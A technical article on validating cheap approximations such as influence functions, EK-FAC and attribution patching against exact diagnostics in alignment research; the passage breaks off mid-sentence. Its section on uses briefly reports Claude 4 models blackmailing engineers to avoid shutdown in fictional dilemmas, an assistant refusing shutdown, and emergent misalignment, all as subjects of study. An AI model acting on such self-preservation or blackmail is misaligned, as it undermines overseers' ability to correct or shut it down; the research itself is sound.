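# Validating cheap approximations of expensive diagnostics in alignment research

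## Costly diagnostics and their cheap substitutes

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend. Much of this work is diagnostic. When a trained model does something unwanted, researchers look for the cause in its training data, its internal components, or how its error changes when its settings shift slightly. Exact measurements often take too much compute for a large model, so researchers use an approximation that takes less. They validate it by comparing it with the exact measurement on a small sample to find out how much to trust it, then rely on it everywhere else.

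The developers of OLMo 2 7B, an open language model, released copies from before and after direct preference optimisation, a late training stage in which the model learns from pairs of answers, one accepted and one rejected. The earlier copy refused certain harmful requests, but the later one complied if they came with a formatting instruction such as "no more than 50 words". In *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri, writing for the interpretability company Goodfire, tried to find which of the 378,000 answer pairs had taught the model this. They ranked the pairs by a similarity score computed from the model's internal states, removed the top 30,000 and repeated the training stage. The rate of harmful responses fell by 63%.

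Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, studied a model at OpenAI that had learned to give inaccurate health information and then began to misbehave on unrelated subjects, a pattern called emergent misalignment. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that represents a model's internal state as a sum of many simpler patterns, or latents. Their autoencoders typically have two million latents, and testing each one exactly would require suppressing it and running the model again, so they used derivatives to estimate all the effects at once and kept the top 100. They then tested each of these by strengthening or weakening it while the model wrote new answers.

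### Parameters, gradients and interventions

A neural network turns an input into an output using many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them to lower the loss, which measures how badly the model's predictions fit the training examples. The gradient of the loss lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss rises when that parameter increases slightly and the others stay fixed. The Hessian is the table of the loss's second derivatives. Its entry in row *i* and column *j* gives how fast the gradient's entry for parameter *i* changes as parameter *j* increases. The Hessian therefore describes the curvature of the loss, such as whether the loss rises sharply or gradually as the parameters move away from their trained values.

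A trained model's parameters stay fixed while it runs, but its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes, depend on the input. An intervention overwrites an activation and lets the rest of the computation proceed. In activation patching, the new value comes from a run on a contrasting input, such as the same prompt with a different name. If the output changes a lot, the component that produced the activation mattered for that behaviour.

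### Why the exact measurements cost so much

The number of entries in the Hessian is the square of the number of parameters, so a model with a billion parameters has a Hessian with $10^{18}$ entries. Storing it at four bytes an entry takes four million terabytes. Influence calculations need the inverse of the Hessian, and the number of operations needed to invert it grows with the cube of the number of parameters (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022, *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*). For this model, that is about $10^{27}$ operations, which would take some 30,000 years on a machine that performs $10^{15}$ a second.

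An influence score estimates how one training example affects a chosen output of the trained model. The direct method is to train again without the example and compare, which takes one full training run per example. Statisticians worked out a shortcut in the 1970s. Give a training example *z* a little extra weight. Its gradient now pushes on the parameters, the curvature of the loss over the whole dataset resists, and the parameters settle where the two balance. To a first approximation, the change in an output *f* per unit of extra weight is

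$$I_f(z) = -\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(z)$$

where $\nabla f$ is the gradient of the output, $\nabla L(z)$ is the gradient of the loss on the example, and $H$ is the Hessian. Iterative solvers can find the product $H^{-1}\nabla f$ without ever writing the Hessian down. Even so, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, note that every step costs at least as much as a gradient and that an accurate answer often takes thousands of steps. The formula also needs $\nabla L(z)$ for every candidate example. Across a whole pretraining corpus those gradients would cost as much as pretraining itself, millions of dollars, and a naive search would pay that again for each new question.

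Randomness adds to the compute that retraining requires. Two training runs on the same data give different models because the starting parameters and the order of the examples are random. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) estimated that for a small image classifier, the variance from this randomness was 3.43 times the variance from changing the training data. For two language tasks, the ratios were 0.19 and 0.39. Researchers usually average over several runs, so a test with 100 subsets of the data and five runs on each takes 500 training runs.

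Comparing gradients seems to need less computation, since it doesn't use the Hessian. If two examples have gradients that point the same way, as measured by the cosine of the angle between them, training on either one moves the model in the same direction. But one gradient of a seven-billion-parameter model takes 14 gigabytes at two bytes per entry, and the gradients for all 378,000 answer pairs in the OLMo case would take about 5.3 petabytes. Grosse and colleagues could hold only a handful of full gradients in memory, and loading them from disk was slower than recomputing them. Researchers therefore compress gradients or replace them. In the OLMo case, a gradient-based approximation took about 128 GPU-hours to rank the training set, compared with 12 for the similarity score between internal states. The internal-state score also gave the larger reduction when Xiao and Aranguri removed 30,000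 pairs, though the gradient-based ranking did better at the smallest number of removals they tried.

Attributing a model's behavior to its internal components by exact patching takes a separate forward pass, or run of the model from input to output, for every component on every prompt. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) reports that a 1,024-token prompt has 2.7 billion neuron activations to patch in Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters. The result also depends on the baseline, the reference input or activation that supplies the replacement value, so a careful researcher averages over many baselines. With 100 such prompts and ten baselines for each, exact patching takes 2.7 trillion forward passes. Attribution patching estimates the same effects from gradients, and scores every component with two forward passes and one backward pass for each pair of prompt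 and baseline.

### Proxy, reference quantity and target effect

A proxy is a number that replaces a measurement requiring more compute, called the reference quantity. The target effect is what the researcher ultimately wants to know. In the OpenAI study, the proxy was the derivative-based score for each latent. The reference quantity was the change in loss after setting that latent to its average value and rerunning the model. The target effect was the amount of misbehaviour in new answers, which Dupre la Tour and Mossing measured separately by steering the model and grading its answers.

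Researchers describe the agreement between a proxy and a reference quantity with a few standard numbers. Pearson correlation measures how closely the paired values follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks, so it depends only on how similarly the two quantities order the items. The regression slope is the change in the reference quantity per unit change in the proxy along the best-fitting line. The residual for an item is the reference quantity minus the proxy, and mean absolute error is the average size of the residuals. Suppose the exact effects of four components are 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the proxy gives 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Both correlations are 1, the slope is 10, and the mean absolute error is 2.25.

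A proxy can match the quantity it is checked against and still fail to predict the target effect. Bae and colleagues trained a small network on images of handwritten digits. For each of twenty training images, they used an influence score to predict how deleting that image alone would change the test loss. They compared these predictions with the results of retraining from scratch and with the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), which starts from the trained model and finds parameters that raise the loss on the deleted image, while penalties keep the other predictions and the parameters close to where they were. The influence scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.98 and a Spearman correlation of 0.99 with the PBRF, but only −0.55 and 0.01 with retraining. Twenty deletions are too few to take the −0.55 literally, but the pattern recurred in four larger image networks. Across all five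 networks, the Spearman correlation was between −0.08 and 0.12 with retraining and between 0.52 and 0.99 with the PBRF.

Researchers disagree about what to conclude from this. Bae and colleagues argue that the estimators work well and that people had misunderstood which quantity they estimate. They consider the PBRF good enough for many practical purposes, such as finding mislabelled examples. They add that retraining is a flawed standard of comparison, because part of the change it produces comes from training for longer, not from deleting the example. A reader of *Influence functions*, an explanatory post for safety researchers, objected that someone trying to interpret a model really cares about retraining. The post's author partly agreed, saying that an approximation around the final model will miss an abrupt change that some data triggered midway through training. Grosse and colleagues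 likewise tested their scores against the PBRF and left open how well it captures the training phenomena they wanted to understand. Which side is right depends on the use. For a researcher who plans to delete data and retrain, a correlation of 0.98 with the PBRF is weak evidence that the deletion will work.

Computing influence functions exactly does not close this gap by itself, because the result is still a straight-line extrapolation from a tiny change in an example's weight to its complete removal. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) uses MAGIC, a method that computes the influence function of a training run exactly, and checks the results by retraining. According to *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026), influence functions accurately capture the effect of leaving out one example in linear and logistic regression, but their assumptions fail for frontier models.

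### Constants that researchers fit

When a proxy's errors follow a regular pattern, one extra number may correct them, such as a constant that multiplies every estimate. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) removed groups of between 0.25% and 25% of the training data from logistic regression models on five datasets. Influence functions ranked the groups' effects well, with Spearman correlations of 0.89 to 0.99, but most of the predicted effects were too small. A single multiplier would correct them if they were all too small by the same proportion.

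An offset adds the same number to each estimate, which suits errors that mostly have the same sign. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, observed that the errors of many components share a sign on a single prompt. They measure a small sample of components exactly, take the median residual, and add it to the estimates for the remaining components.

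Damping is a small positive number added to the diagonal of the Hessian. Without it, the Hessian of a neural network may have no inverse, because the loss is flat in some directions. Damping also penalises movement away from the trained parameters, so its value partly determines which reference quantity the score approximates.

Methods that build an estimate from many steps or random draws have sampler settings, such as the step size, the number of steps, the number of examples in each random batch and the number of repeated draws. These settings serve to reduce noise and prevent the error that comes from stopping too early. For example, an influence solver that works from random batches diverges if its step size is too large and returns an unfinished answer if it takes too few steps. Some attribution methods have a similar setting. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes a variant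 that averages the gradient over a chosen number of points between two inputs.

Each of these numbers comes from one combination of model, dataset, task and stage of training. Using it unchanged for another combination assumes that the proxy errs in the same way there.

### What alignment researchers use them for

The most direct use of influence scores is repairing training data. Anthropic reports that it was at first unclear why its Claude 4 models took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing engineers to avoid a shutdown. Influence scores could narrow the search for the training data responsible, but inaccurate scores can make the problem worse. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on harmful career advice until about 45% of its answers to test questions were misaligned. Removing a random fifth of the advice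 barely changed this rate. Removing the fifth with the highest influence scores lowered it to about 40%, while removing the fifth with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55%. They trained twelve models for each condition, so chance in a single run does not explain the gap. A researcher with the ranking reversed would have removed the lowest-scoring fifth and increased the misalignment they meant to reduce.

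Influence scores also serve as evidence about why a model behaves as it does. Grosse and colleagues examined a dialogue in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential training passages only shared words with the dialogue, such as "continue" and "existing". For a model with 52 billion, they included a scene from a novel in which a computer called Hal pleads with its crew to stay, and a story about a man close to death in the desert. From this and similar cases, they concluded that such role-play comes from imitating text and not from sophisticated planning. A mistake about the cause could lead a developer to dismiss a model that does pursue its own survival, or to spend months on one that is only imitating science fiction. The evidence is limited because they computed influence on pretrained models, although the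 assistant had gone through further training, and searched only part of the corpus.

Researchers use curvature measurements to compare trained models and to look for points in training where a model's internal organisation changes. If a proxy for curvature drifts for some other reason, such as a badly chosen step size, it can lead a researcher to report a change that never happened.

Researchers use component scores to decide what to monitor or suppress. In the OpenAI study, the same latent ranked first for two different faults, broad misalignment and undue validation of users' beliefs. Strengthening it increased misalignment by 53%, more than strengthening any other shortlisted latent did. The steering test could catch latents that the proxy had ranked too high, but not those it had wrongly left off the shortlist, because they were never tested. Kramár and colleagues found two kinds of situation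 in which attribution patching gives a low score to a component with a large effect. A developer who suppresses only the components on such a shortlist may therefore leave an important one in place.

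## Approximating the Hessian in influence scores

Researchers cannot invert the Hessian of a large model, so they compute influence scores with a simpler matrix instead. They usually get that matrix by making several substitutions, each of which discards some information about how the loss curves. The error from each substitution depends on how far training has gone and on whether the researcher wants to predict the result of retraining or of a small adjustment to the finished model.

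### Deriving the score

Let $C(\theta)$ be the average loss over the $N$ training examples. Give one example $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$, and let $r(\epsilon)$ be the parameters that minimise $C(\theta) + \epsilon L(z, \theta)$. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so for every small $\epsilon$

$$\nabla C(r(\epsilon)) + \epsilon \nabla L(z, r(\epsilon)) = 0$$

Differentiating with respect to $\epsilon$ at $\epsilon = 0$ gives $H r'(0) + \nabla L(z) = 0$. The parameters therefore change at the rate $r'(0) = -H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$, and an output $f$ changes at the rate $-\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(z)$, which is the influence score. Removing the example means setting $\epsilon$ to $-1/N$, so the predicted change in the output is the score times $-1/N$.

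This derivation assumes that the trained parameters are a minimum, since otherwise the equation fails at $\epsilon = 0$, and that the Hessian is invertible. If the loss is flat in some direction, many parameter settings minimise it equally well and $r(\epsilon)$ is not a single point. Logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters meets both conditions, but neural networks usually meet neither. A network with more parameters than training examples has many minima, and Grosse and colleagues note that developers typically stop training before reaching one, to save compute and avoid overfitting.

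### The Gauss-Newton matrix

The loss of a network curves for two reasons: the loss is a curved function of the network's outputs, and the outputs are curved functions of its parameters. The Hessian is the sum of two matrices that correspond to these:

$$H = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i J_i^{\top} H^{u}_i J_i}_{G} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \sum_k g_{ik} \nabla^2 u_{ik}}_{R}$$

Here $u_{ik}$ is the network's $k$-th output on example $i$, $J_i$ contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters, and $g_{ik}$ and $H^{u}_i$ are the first and second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. The generalised Gauss-Newton matrix is $G$ alone, so using it discards $R$, the curvature of the network itself.

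The substitution is exact if the outputs are linear in the parameters, or if the network fits every example so well that all the $g_{ik}$ are zero. A minimum of the average loss does not guarantee that they are zero, because the gradients of different examples can cancel. Very wide networks are close to the linear case, since their outputs change almost linearly during training.

A network with two layers of one weight each shows the difference. Its output for an input of 1 is $w_1 w_2$, and the loss is half the squared error. At $w_1 = w_2 = 1$ with a target of 0,

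$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad G = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues of a curvature matrix are the curvatures along its principal directions. Those of $H$ are 3 and −1, so the loss curves downwards in one direction and this point is not a minimum. Those of $G$ are 2 and 0. With squared error or cross-entropy (the usual loss for language models), the eigenvalues of $G$ are never negative, which makes $G$ much safer to invert than $H$. They can still be zero, so $G$ needs damping too.

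For cross-entropy, $G$ equals the Fisher information matrix. A researcher can estimate it by drawing labels from the model's predictions, computing the gradient for each label, and averaging the gradients' outer products. Using the training data's labels instead gives the empirical Fisher matrix. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, warn that the empirical matrix lacks the properties of the true one. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) uses the empirical matrix on purpose, on the grounds that the derivation concerns the objective the model was trained on.

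Numerical checks can show that the solver and the data sample are adequate even when the matrix is a poor approximation of the Hessian. In *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026), an influence study of models that handle images and text, the empirical Fisher matrix was easy to invert accurately, and separate samples of the data gave almost the same ranking of training examples (Spearman correlation 0.993). The study still adopted a different approximation, EK-FAC.

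### Splitting the matrix by layer

The next substitution keeps only the entries of $G$ for which both parameters belong to the same layer. This block-diagonal matrix takes much less computation to invert, because each block can be inverted separately. With ten layers of equal size, inversion takes 100 times fewer operations.

The block-diagonal approximation ignores interactions between layers. In the two-weight network, raising either weight raises the output, so a decrease in one can compensate for an increase in the other. The block-diagonal version of $G$ is the identity matrix, which doesn't capture this. The approximation is exact when the terms linking each pair of layers average to zero over the training data. Theoretical work gives some reason to expect these terms to be small in networks with one hidden layer and many output classes, but little is proved about deeper networks.

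A single layer is still too large. One with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, and its block has $10^{12}$ entries. But the gradients in a layer have a simple structure. For the weight connecting input $i$ to output $j$, the gradient is $a_i s_j$, where $a_i$ is the activation coming in and $s_j$ is the gradient at the output. K-FAC, short for Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, replaces the average of a product by a product of averages:

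$$G_{\text{layer}} = \mathbb{E}\left[a a^{\top} \otimes s s^{\top}\right] \approx \mathbb{E}\left[a a^{\top}\right] \otimes \mathbb{E}\left[s s^{\top}\right] = A \otimes S$$

The symbol $\otimes$ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies each entry of the first matrix by the entire second matrix. In the example, $A$ and $S$ have only a million entries each, and inverting them separately is enough to invert their Kronecker product.

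EK-FAC, the eigenvalue-corrected version, approximates the original block more closely than K-FAC does. It takes its axes from the eigenvectors of $A$ and $S$, then measures the average squared gradient along each axis. *Under the Influence* (2026) notes that this takes one extra pass over the data. EK-FAC discards any interaction between the axes, so it is exact only if they are the true principal directions of the block. K-FAC uses the same axes but sets the curvature along each to an eigenvalue of $A$ times an eigenvalue of $S$, so it also loses the link between how strongly a weight's input fires and how large its gradient is. It is exact if the two are independent.

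Suppose a layer has a single weight, and that $a$ and $s$ are both 2 on half the examples and 0 on the rest. The true curvature is the average of $a^2 s^2$, which is 8. EK-FAC measures this average directly, so it also gives 8. K-FAC multiplies the average of $a^2$ by the average of $s^2$, which gives 4. This doubles every influence score that depends on this weight.

EK-FAC handles only linear and convolutional layers, and convolutional layers require further assumptions about how gradients vary across an image. In language models, researchers often restrict it to the MLP layers, the fully connected layers that alternate with attention. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) does this, using EK-FAC as a practical compromise between computation and accuracy. The resulting scores leave out any influence a training example has through the attention weights.

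The last substitution replaces the matrix with the identity. The influence score is then, up to sign, the dot product of two gradients, and it contains no information about curvature. This is exact, up to a constant factor, only if the loss curves equally in every direction.

### How damping changes the ranking

Suppose a model has two parameters and the Hessian $\text{diag}(100, 1)$, so the loss curves sharply in the first direction and gently in the second. The gradient of the query, the output under study, is $(1, 1)$. One training example has the gradient $(10, 0)$ and another has $(0, 1)$. Ignoring the minus sign, their exact scores are $10/100 = 0.1$ and $1/1 = 1$. The second example has ten times the influence because it pushes the model in the direction where the loss curves gently. Replacing the Hessian with the identity gives scores of 10 and 1, which reverses the ranking.

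Damping adds a constant $\lambda$ to every eigenvalue. The scores become

$$\frac{10}{100 + \lambda} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{1}{1 + \lambda}$$

At $\lambda = 10$, both scores equal $1/11$, or about 0.09. At $\lambda = 100$, they are 0.05 and 0.01, so the first example now ranks higher. Rescaling cannot correct the order, because multiplying both scores by the same positive number leaves it unchanged. As the damping $\lambda$ grows further, the ranking approaches the one given by replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix.

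An iterative solver can introduce unintended damping. LiSSA, the solver researchers have most often used for influence scores, starts from a rough guess at $H^{-1}\nabla f$ and corrects it step by step. Its step size has to be small enough for the steepest direction, so progress in shallow directions is slow. In the example, with no damping, a starting guess of zero and a step size of 0.005, the steep direction is within 1% of the right answer after seven steps, but the shallow direction needs about 920. Stopping after 20 steps gives scores of 0.100 and 0.095, which are in the wrong order. Wang and colleagues show that stopping after $J$ steps of size $\alpha$ acts roughly like extra damping of $1/(\alpha J)$, which is 10 for the 20 steps here.

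They also tested whether the shallow directions matter in real networks by computing scores for two small image classifiers using only directions with curvature above some threshold. As the threshold rose, the scores became markedly worse at predicting the results of retraining. Stopping a solver early can therefore give misleading scores. In *Cross-Modal Latent Influence*, the ten most influential training examples after 10 solver iterations included none of the top ten after 160.

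Published damping values vary widely. Bae and colleagues used 0.001, Wang and colleagues used between 0.0009 and 0.1, and *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* used $10^{-12}$ for EK-FAC. These values are not directly comparable, because the effect of damping depends on its size relative to the curvatures it is added to. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) treats damping as a setting to tune, but a researcher who lacks the compute to retrain models needs another way to choose it.

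### Which substitutions do the most damage

In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough that they could compute the exact Hessian and measure how much each substitution degraded the influence scores. They trained fully connected networks on the Digits dataset, which has 1,797 images of handwritten digits at 8 by 8 pixels, and used smooth (tanh) activations so that $R$ would not vanish within layers. For each setting, they trained 50 networks on each of 100 random halves of the training data, or 5,000 in total.

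They scored each method by its linear datamodeling score (LDS), the rank correlation between these retrained networks' actual outputs and the outputs predicted from the influence scores. They also measured the error of each approximate inverse by multiplying it by the exact Hessian and checking how much the product changed training gradients. They used no damping, so that it could not favour one method, and ignored directions with curvature below $10^{-4}$.

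Better approximations generally predicted retraining better. The exact Hessian did about as well as the Gauss-Newton matrix or better, and the block-diagonal form, EK-FAC and K-FAC followed in that order. But the steps that added the most matrix error often weren't the ones that hurt predictions most. The table shows how much each step contributed to the total matrix error and to the total fall in LDS between the exact Hessian and K-FAC, for a network with eight hidden layers of 16 units.

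| Substitution | Share of error, 10 epochs | Share of LDS loss, 10 epochs | Share of error, 1,000 epochs | Share of LDS loss, 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to Gauss-Newton | 3.5% | 71.6% | 0.04% | 5.2% |
| Gauss-Newton to block-diagonal | 6.7% | 13.1% | 8.3% | 47.0% |
| Block-diagonal to EK-FAC | 29.6% | −2.3% (a gain) | 50.7% | 8.7% |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 60.2% | 17.6% | 41.0% | 39.2% |

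After 10 epochs, or passes through the training data, the Gauss-Newton step caused only 3.5% of the matrix error but about 72% of the loss in LDS. By 1,000 epochs, its share of the loss in LDS had fallen to about 5%. This is consistent with the algebra, because $R$ shrinks as the network fits its examples better, a decline that Hong and colleagues measured. The methods' scores also moved closer together as training continued, so the later percentages are shares of a smaller loss in LDS.

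Depth made the approximations worse. Deeper networks had a larger $R$, stronger links between layers, and principal directions that EK-FAC's axes matched less well. Width had a much weaker effect. Because the links between layers grow with depth, theoretical support for the block-diagonal form in shallow classifiers is not enough to assume it is harmless in deep ones.

The 72% figure is less certain than it looks, because it comes from a deep network early in training, and Hong and colleagues report appreciable uncertainty in LDS both early in training and in deep networks. Making the substitutions in a different order could also change the shares. Hong and colleagues did not vary the cutoff of $10^{-4}$, which matters because shallow directions can carry much of the useful signal.

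They also caution that the LDS values and the ranking of methods may not carry over to larger models. They tested no convolutional networks or transformers, whose curvature has a different structure. Very wide networks may also behave more linearly, which would shrink $R$. The experiment still shows that a small matrix error doesn't guarantee a small loss in predictive accuracy. It would be worth testing the Gauss-Newton step directly on language models that developers stop training before convergence.

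### Why damped scores differ from retraining

Bae and colleagues split the gap between influence scores and the effect of retraining into five parts by changing one thing at a time:

- **Warm-start gap:** retraining from a random start can reach a different minimum from continuing at the trained parameters.
- **Proximity gap:** damping penalises movement away from the trained parameters.
- **Non-convergence gap:** if the original model had not finished training, retraining also changes it by training it for longer.
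- **Linearisation error:** the score extrapolates in a straight line from a tiny change in weight.
- **Solver error:** the solver does not find the exact inverse product.

They measured each part by how much it changed the network's outputs on the training data, in models ranging from logistic regression to a small transformer. In the neural networks, the warm-start, proximity and non-convergence gaps were the largest parts, and in most of these networks the linearisation and solver errors were at least ten times smaller. The non-convergence gap was the largest in the transformer, which they stopped training after 10 epochs because it began to overfit.

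The PBRF removes the three large gaps by changing the question. It adjusts the trained parameters $\theta^s$, which need not be a minimum, so as to minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i D_i(\theta, \theta^s) - \epsilon L(z, \theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta - \theta^s\rVert^2$$

The term $D_i$ penalizes changed predictions. It is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far the loss on example $i$ rises above its linear approximation taken at the model's current outputs. The last term is the penalty from damping.

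At $\theta^s$, each $D_i$ and its gradient are zero, so the trained parameters minimize this objective when $\epsilon = 0$, even if training stopped early. The part of the curvature that corresponds to $R$ also vanishes because its output gradients are zero, which leaves exactly $G + \lambda I$. *Steering by Influence* (2026) therefore calls the damped Gauss-Newton score the exact influence for a different object. The paper also describes the inverse curvature as favouring influence on the concept under study over directions that broadly disturb the model.

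Whether discarding $R$ is an error depends on the reference quantity, so a researcher has to choose that quantity before deciding which matrix is better. Hong and colleagues compared scores with retraining and found that discarding $R$ hurt predictions early in training. When the reference is the PBRF, discarding $R$ is correct.

Comparing influence scores with continued training from the existing model, instead of with retraining, is not enough to produce close agreement. The scores' Pearson correlation with continued training was only 0.22 for the small digit classifier and −0.28 for VGG13, a larger image network. Both figures are again based on just twenty deletions, but they are far below the correlations with the PBRF.

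Bae and colleagues also varied the settings for the digit classifier. More damping reduced the solver and linearisation errors but widened the proximity gap. Removing more examples at once sharply increased the linearisation error. A damping value that makes the scores agree well with the PBRF can therefore make them worse at predicting retraining, and accuracy on single deletions is weak evidence of accuracy when a large part of the dataset is removed.

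### Correcting EK-FAC with an iterative solver

Wang and colleagues found that improving the inverse often matters a great deal, which is surprising if the solver error is small. The findings differ partly because Bae and colleagues measured the error of LiSSA, which can approach the exact answer given enough steps. EK-FAC's structure introduces errors that remain even when it is fitted on more data. The tests also differed. Wang and colleagues predicted the effect of removing half of the training data and averaged the results over many retrained models, which makes a real effect easier to distinguish from noise.

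ASTRA uses EK-FAC as the starting point for an iterative solver. At each step, the solver computes how far the current answer is from satisfying the equation with the damped Gauss-Newton matrix, then uses EK-FAC's inverse to scale the correction. Directions of low curvature get larger corrections than in LiSSA, so they converge sooner.

Suppose EK-FAC estimates the Hessian $\text{diag}(100, 1)$ as $\text{diag}(50, 2)$. Its scores for the two training examples are then 0.2 and 0.5, instead of the correct 0.1 and 1. With a step size of 0.5, ASTRA brings both scores to within 1% of the correct values in 14 steps, compared with about 920 for the plain solver. In the experiments, ASTRA needed a few hundred steps for each query, while LiSSA can need thousands. Wang and colleagues compared the solvers in four settings. A single step size worked for ASTRA in all four, whereas the best step size for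 the plain solver ranged from 0.01 to 1.

ASTRA raised LDS in almost every setting tested, which included small fully connected networks, the image classifier ResNet-9, and the language model GPT-2. LDS reached about 0.5 in many of them. The largest improvement was for ResNet-9, where EK-FAC's extra assumptions about convolutional layers do the most harm. With scores averaged over several trained models, its LDS rose from 0.25 to 0.6.

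In other settings, the inverse was not the main problem. For one clothing-image dataset, the improvement was much larger after averaging over models, which suggests that randomness in training had been hiding it. ASTRA also keeps the Gauss-Newton substitution, so it cannot recover any accuracy lost in that step. If the shares that Hong and colleagues measured applied, ASTRA could address about 95% of the LDS loss late in training but only 28% of it after 10 epochs. It also does not reduce the compute needed to calculate a gradient for every training example.

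### Replacing the inverse with a covariance

Bayesian influence functions avoid the Hessian altogether. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, sample many slightly different versions of the trained model, favouring those with low training loss and parameters close to the original. They then measure whether the loss on a training example and the output of interest rise and fall together across the samples:

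$$\text{BIF}(z, f) = -\text{Cov}\left(L(z, \theta), f(\theta)\right)$$

In the two-parameter example, the samples have a variance of about $1/100$ in the steep direction and 1 in the shallow one. The covariances are then $10 \times 0.01 = 0.1$ and $1 \times 1 = 1$, which match the exact scores apart from the minus sign. In general, if the model is at a minimum and the samples stay close enough to it, the leading term of the covariance is the ordinary damped score. The strength of the pull towards the original parameters acts as the damping. The covariance also includes effects of higher-order curvature, which the classical formula omits, and it works with any type of layer.

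The errors now come from sampling. The method samples by taking gradient steps with added noise, and the result depends on the step size, the strength of the pull, and the weight given to the training loss. Kreer and colleagues used pull strengths from 300 to 50,000 across their experiments. They acknowledge that they have no rigorous method for choosing such values, which partly define what the score measures.

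On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the method predicted the effects of retraining about as well as EK-FAC, slightly better with less data and slightly worse with more. Both beat plain gradient similarity. LDS varied substantially across five repetitions of the experiment, though the methods' scores tended to rise and fall together. The results were stable across sampler settings as long as the sampling had converged. For this model of about two million parameters, EK-FAC was around five times faster than the method.

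The two methods sometimes gave the same influence opposite signs. For a query image of a lemon, images of oranges had positive influence under one method and negative influence under the other. The paper suggests that both could be right at different levels of detail, since oranges may help a model recognise fruit in general but make it harder to tell one fruit from another.

The language-model results were weaker. Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-14M on Wikipedia text and trained 100 copies on random halves of the data. The Bayesian score's best LDS, from a wide search over sampler settings, was 0.110, compared with 0.221 for EK-FAC and 0.198 for the dot product of gradients. Kreer and colleagues attribute the gap to immature sampling methods and expect to close it. EK-FAC's advantage over the dot product, which uses no curvature, was small next to the reported standard deviations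 of more than 0.1.

On the largest Pythia models tested, with up to 2.8 billion parameters, the method was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC at scoring 400 training sequences against 18 queries. EK-FAC spent much of its time fitting its matrices, which a researcher does once and can reuse for many queries, so the advantage shrinks as the number of queries grows. Retraining models of that size would have taken too much compute, so the comparison measured only speed and doesn't show which method's scores were more accurate.

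## Testing influence scores by retraining

Researchers test influence scores by retraining the model on changed data and comparing the result with the prediction. They can remove one example, a group of examples, or every example with a known property, or they can train on many random subsets. Training is random, so when the change to the data is small, a prediction may fail only because the noise was larger than the effect.

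### Removing one example

In leave-one-out retraining, a researcher scores training examples by their predicted effect on the loss for one test input, then deletes one example, retrains the model, and records the actual change in loss. The researcher repeats this for several examples and correlates the predicted changes with the actual ones. Retraining takes so much compute that most studies cover only a few dozen examples. In *Understanding Data Influence with Differential Approximation*, Tan, Wu and colleagues (2025) used the 30 most influential images for each of three combinations of network and dataset, and found that classic influence estimates correlated poorly with the actual changes.

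To save compute, researchers often continue training briefly from the trained parameters without the example, instead of retraining from scratch. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) did this for roughly 5% of the original training time in their larger experiments. They reported that the two methods gave similar correlations, but Bae and colleagues later found that the starting point made a large difference in neural networks.

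The effect of one example also shrinks as the dataset grows, because its weight in the average loss over $N$ examples is $1/N$. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) point out in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* that this weight is about 0.0067 for Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers, and about 0.000017 for the 60,000 handwritten digits of MNIST.

For two ImageNet test images, Basu and colleagues removed each of the 50 most influential training images in turn and retrained for two extra epochs. The correlations between the influence scores and the measured changes in loss were all below 0.15. When they ran the same two epochs without removing anything, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679 and the loss on the other rose by 0.066. Changes of this size can hide the effect of deleting one image out of 1.2 million, so the low correlations are weak evidence against the scores.

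A good result on the most influential examples can also mislead, because it doesn't guarantee accuracy further down the ranking. On a small convolutional network trained on a tenth of MNIST, Basu and colleagues found high correlations between influence scores and retraining results for the 100 most influential examples, but much lower ones for 100 examples at the 30th percentile of the scores. Leave-one-out retraining also misses redundancy. If the training set contains two copies of a document, deleting either one may change nothing, even if they are the model's only source of information on the subject.

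### Removing groups

Removing a group of examples produces a larger effect than removing a single example, so the effect is easier to distinguish from noise. The usual prediction for a group is the sum of its members' scores. Koh and colleagues tried to make this prediction fail in experiments on logistic regression. For each dataset, they built 1,700 groups of examples. Some groups shared a feature or a class, some formed clusters, and some contained only examples with strongly positive or strongly negative scores. The rank correlations between predicted and actual effects stayed high, although the absolute and relative errors could be large.

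A model that predicts the average of its training data shows why the predicted effects tend to be too small. Suppose the overall average is 0, and a researcher removes a fraction $\alpha$ of the data whose own average is $m$. The new average is

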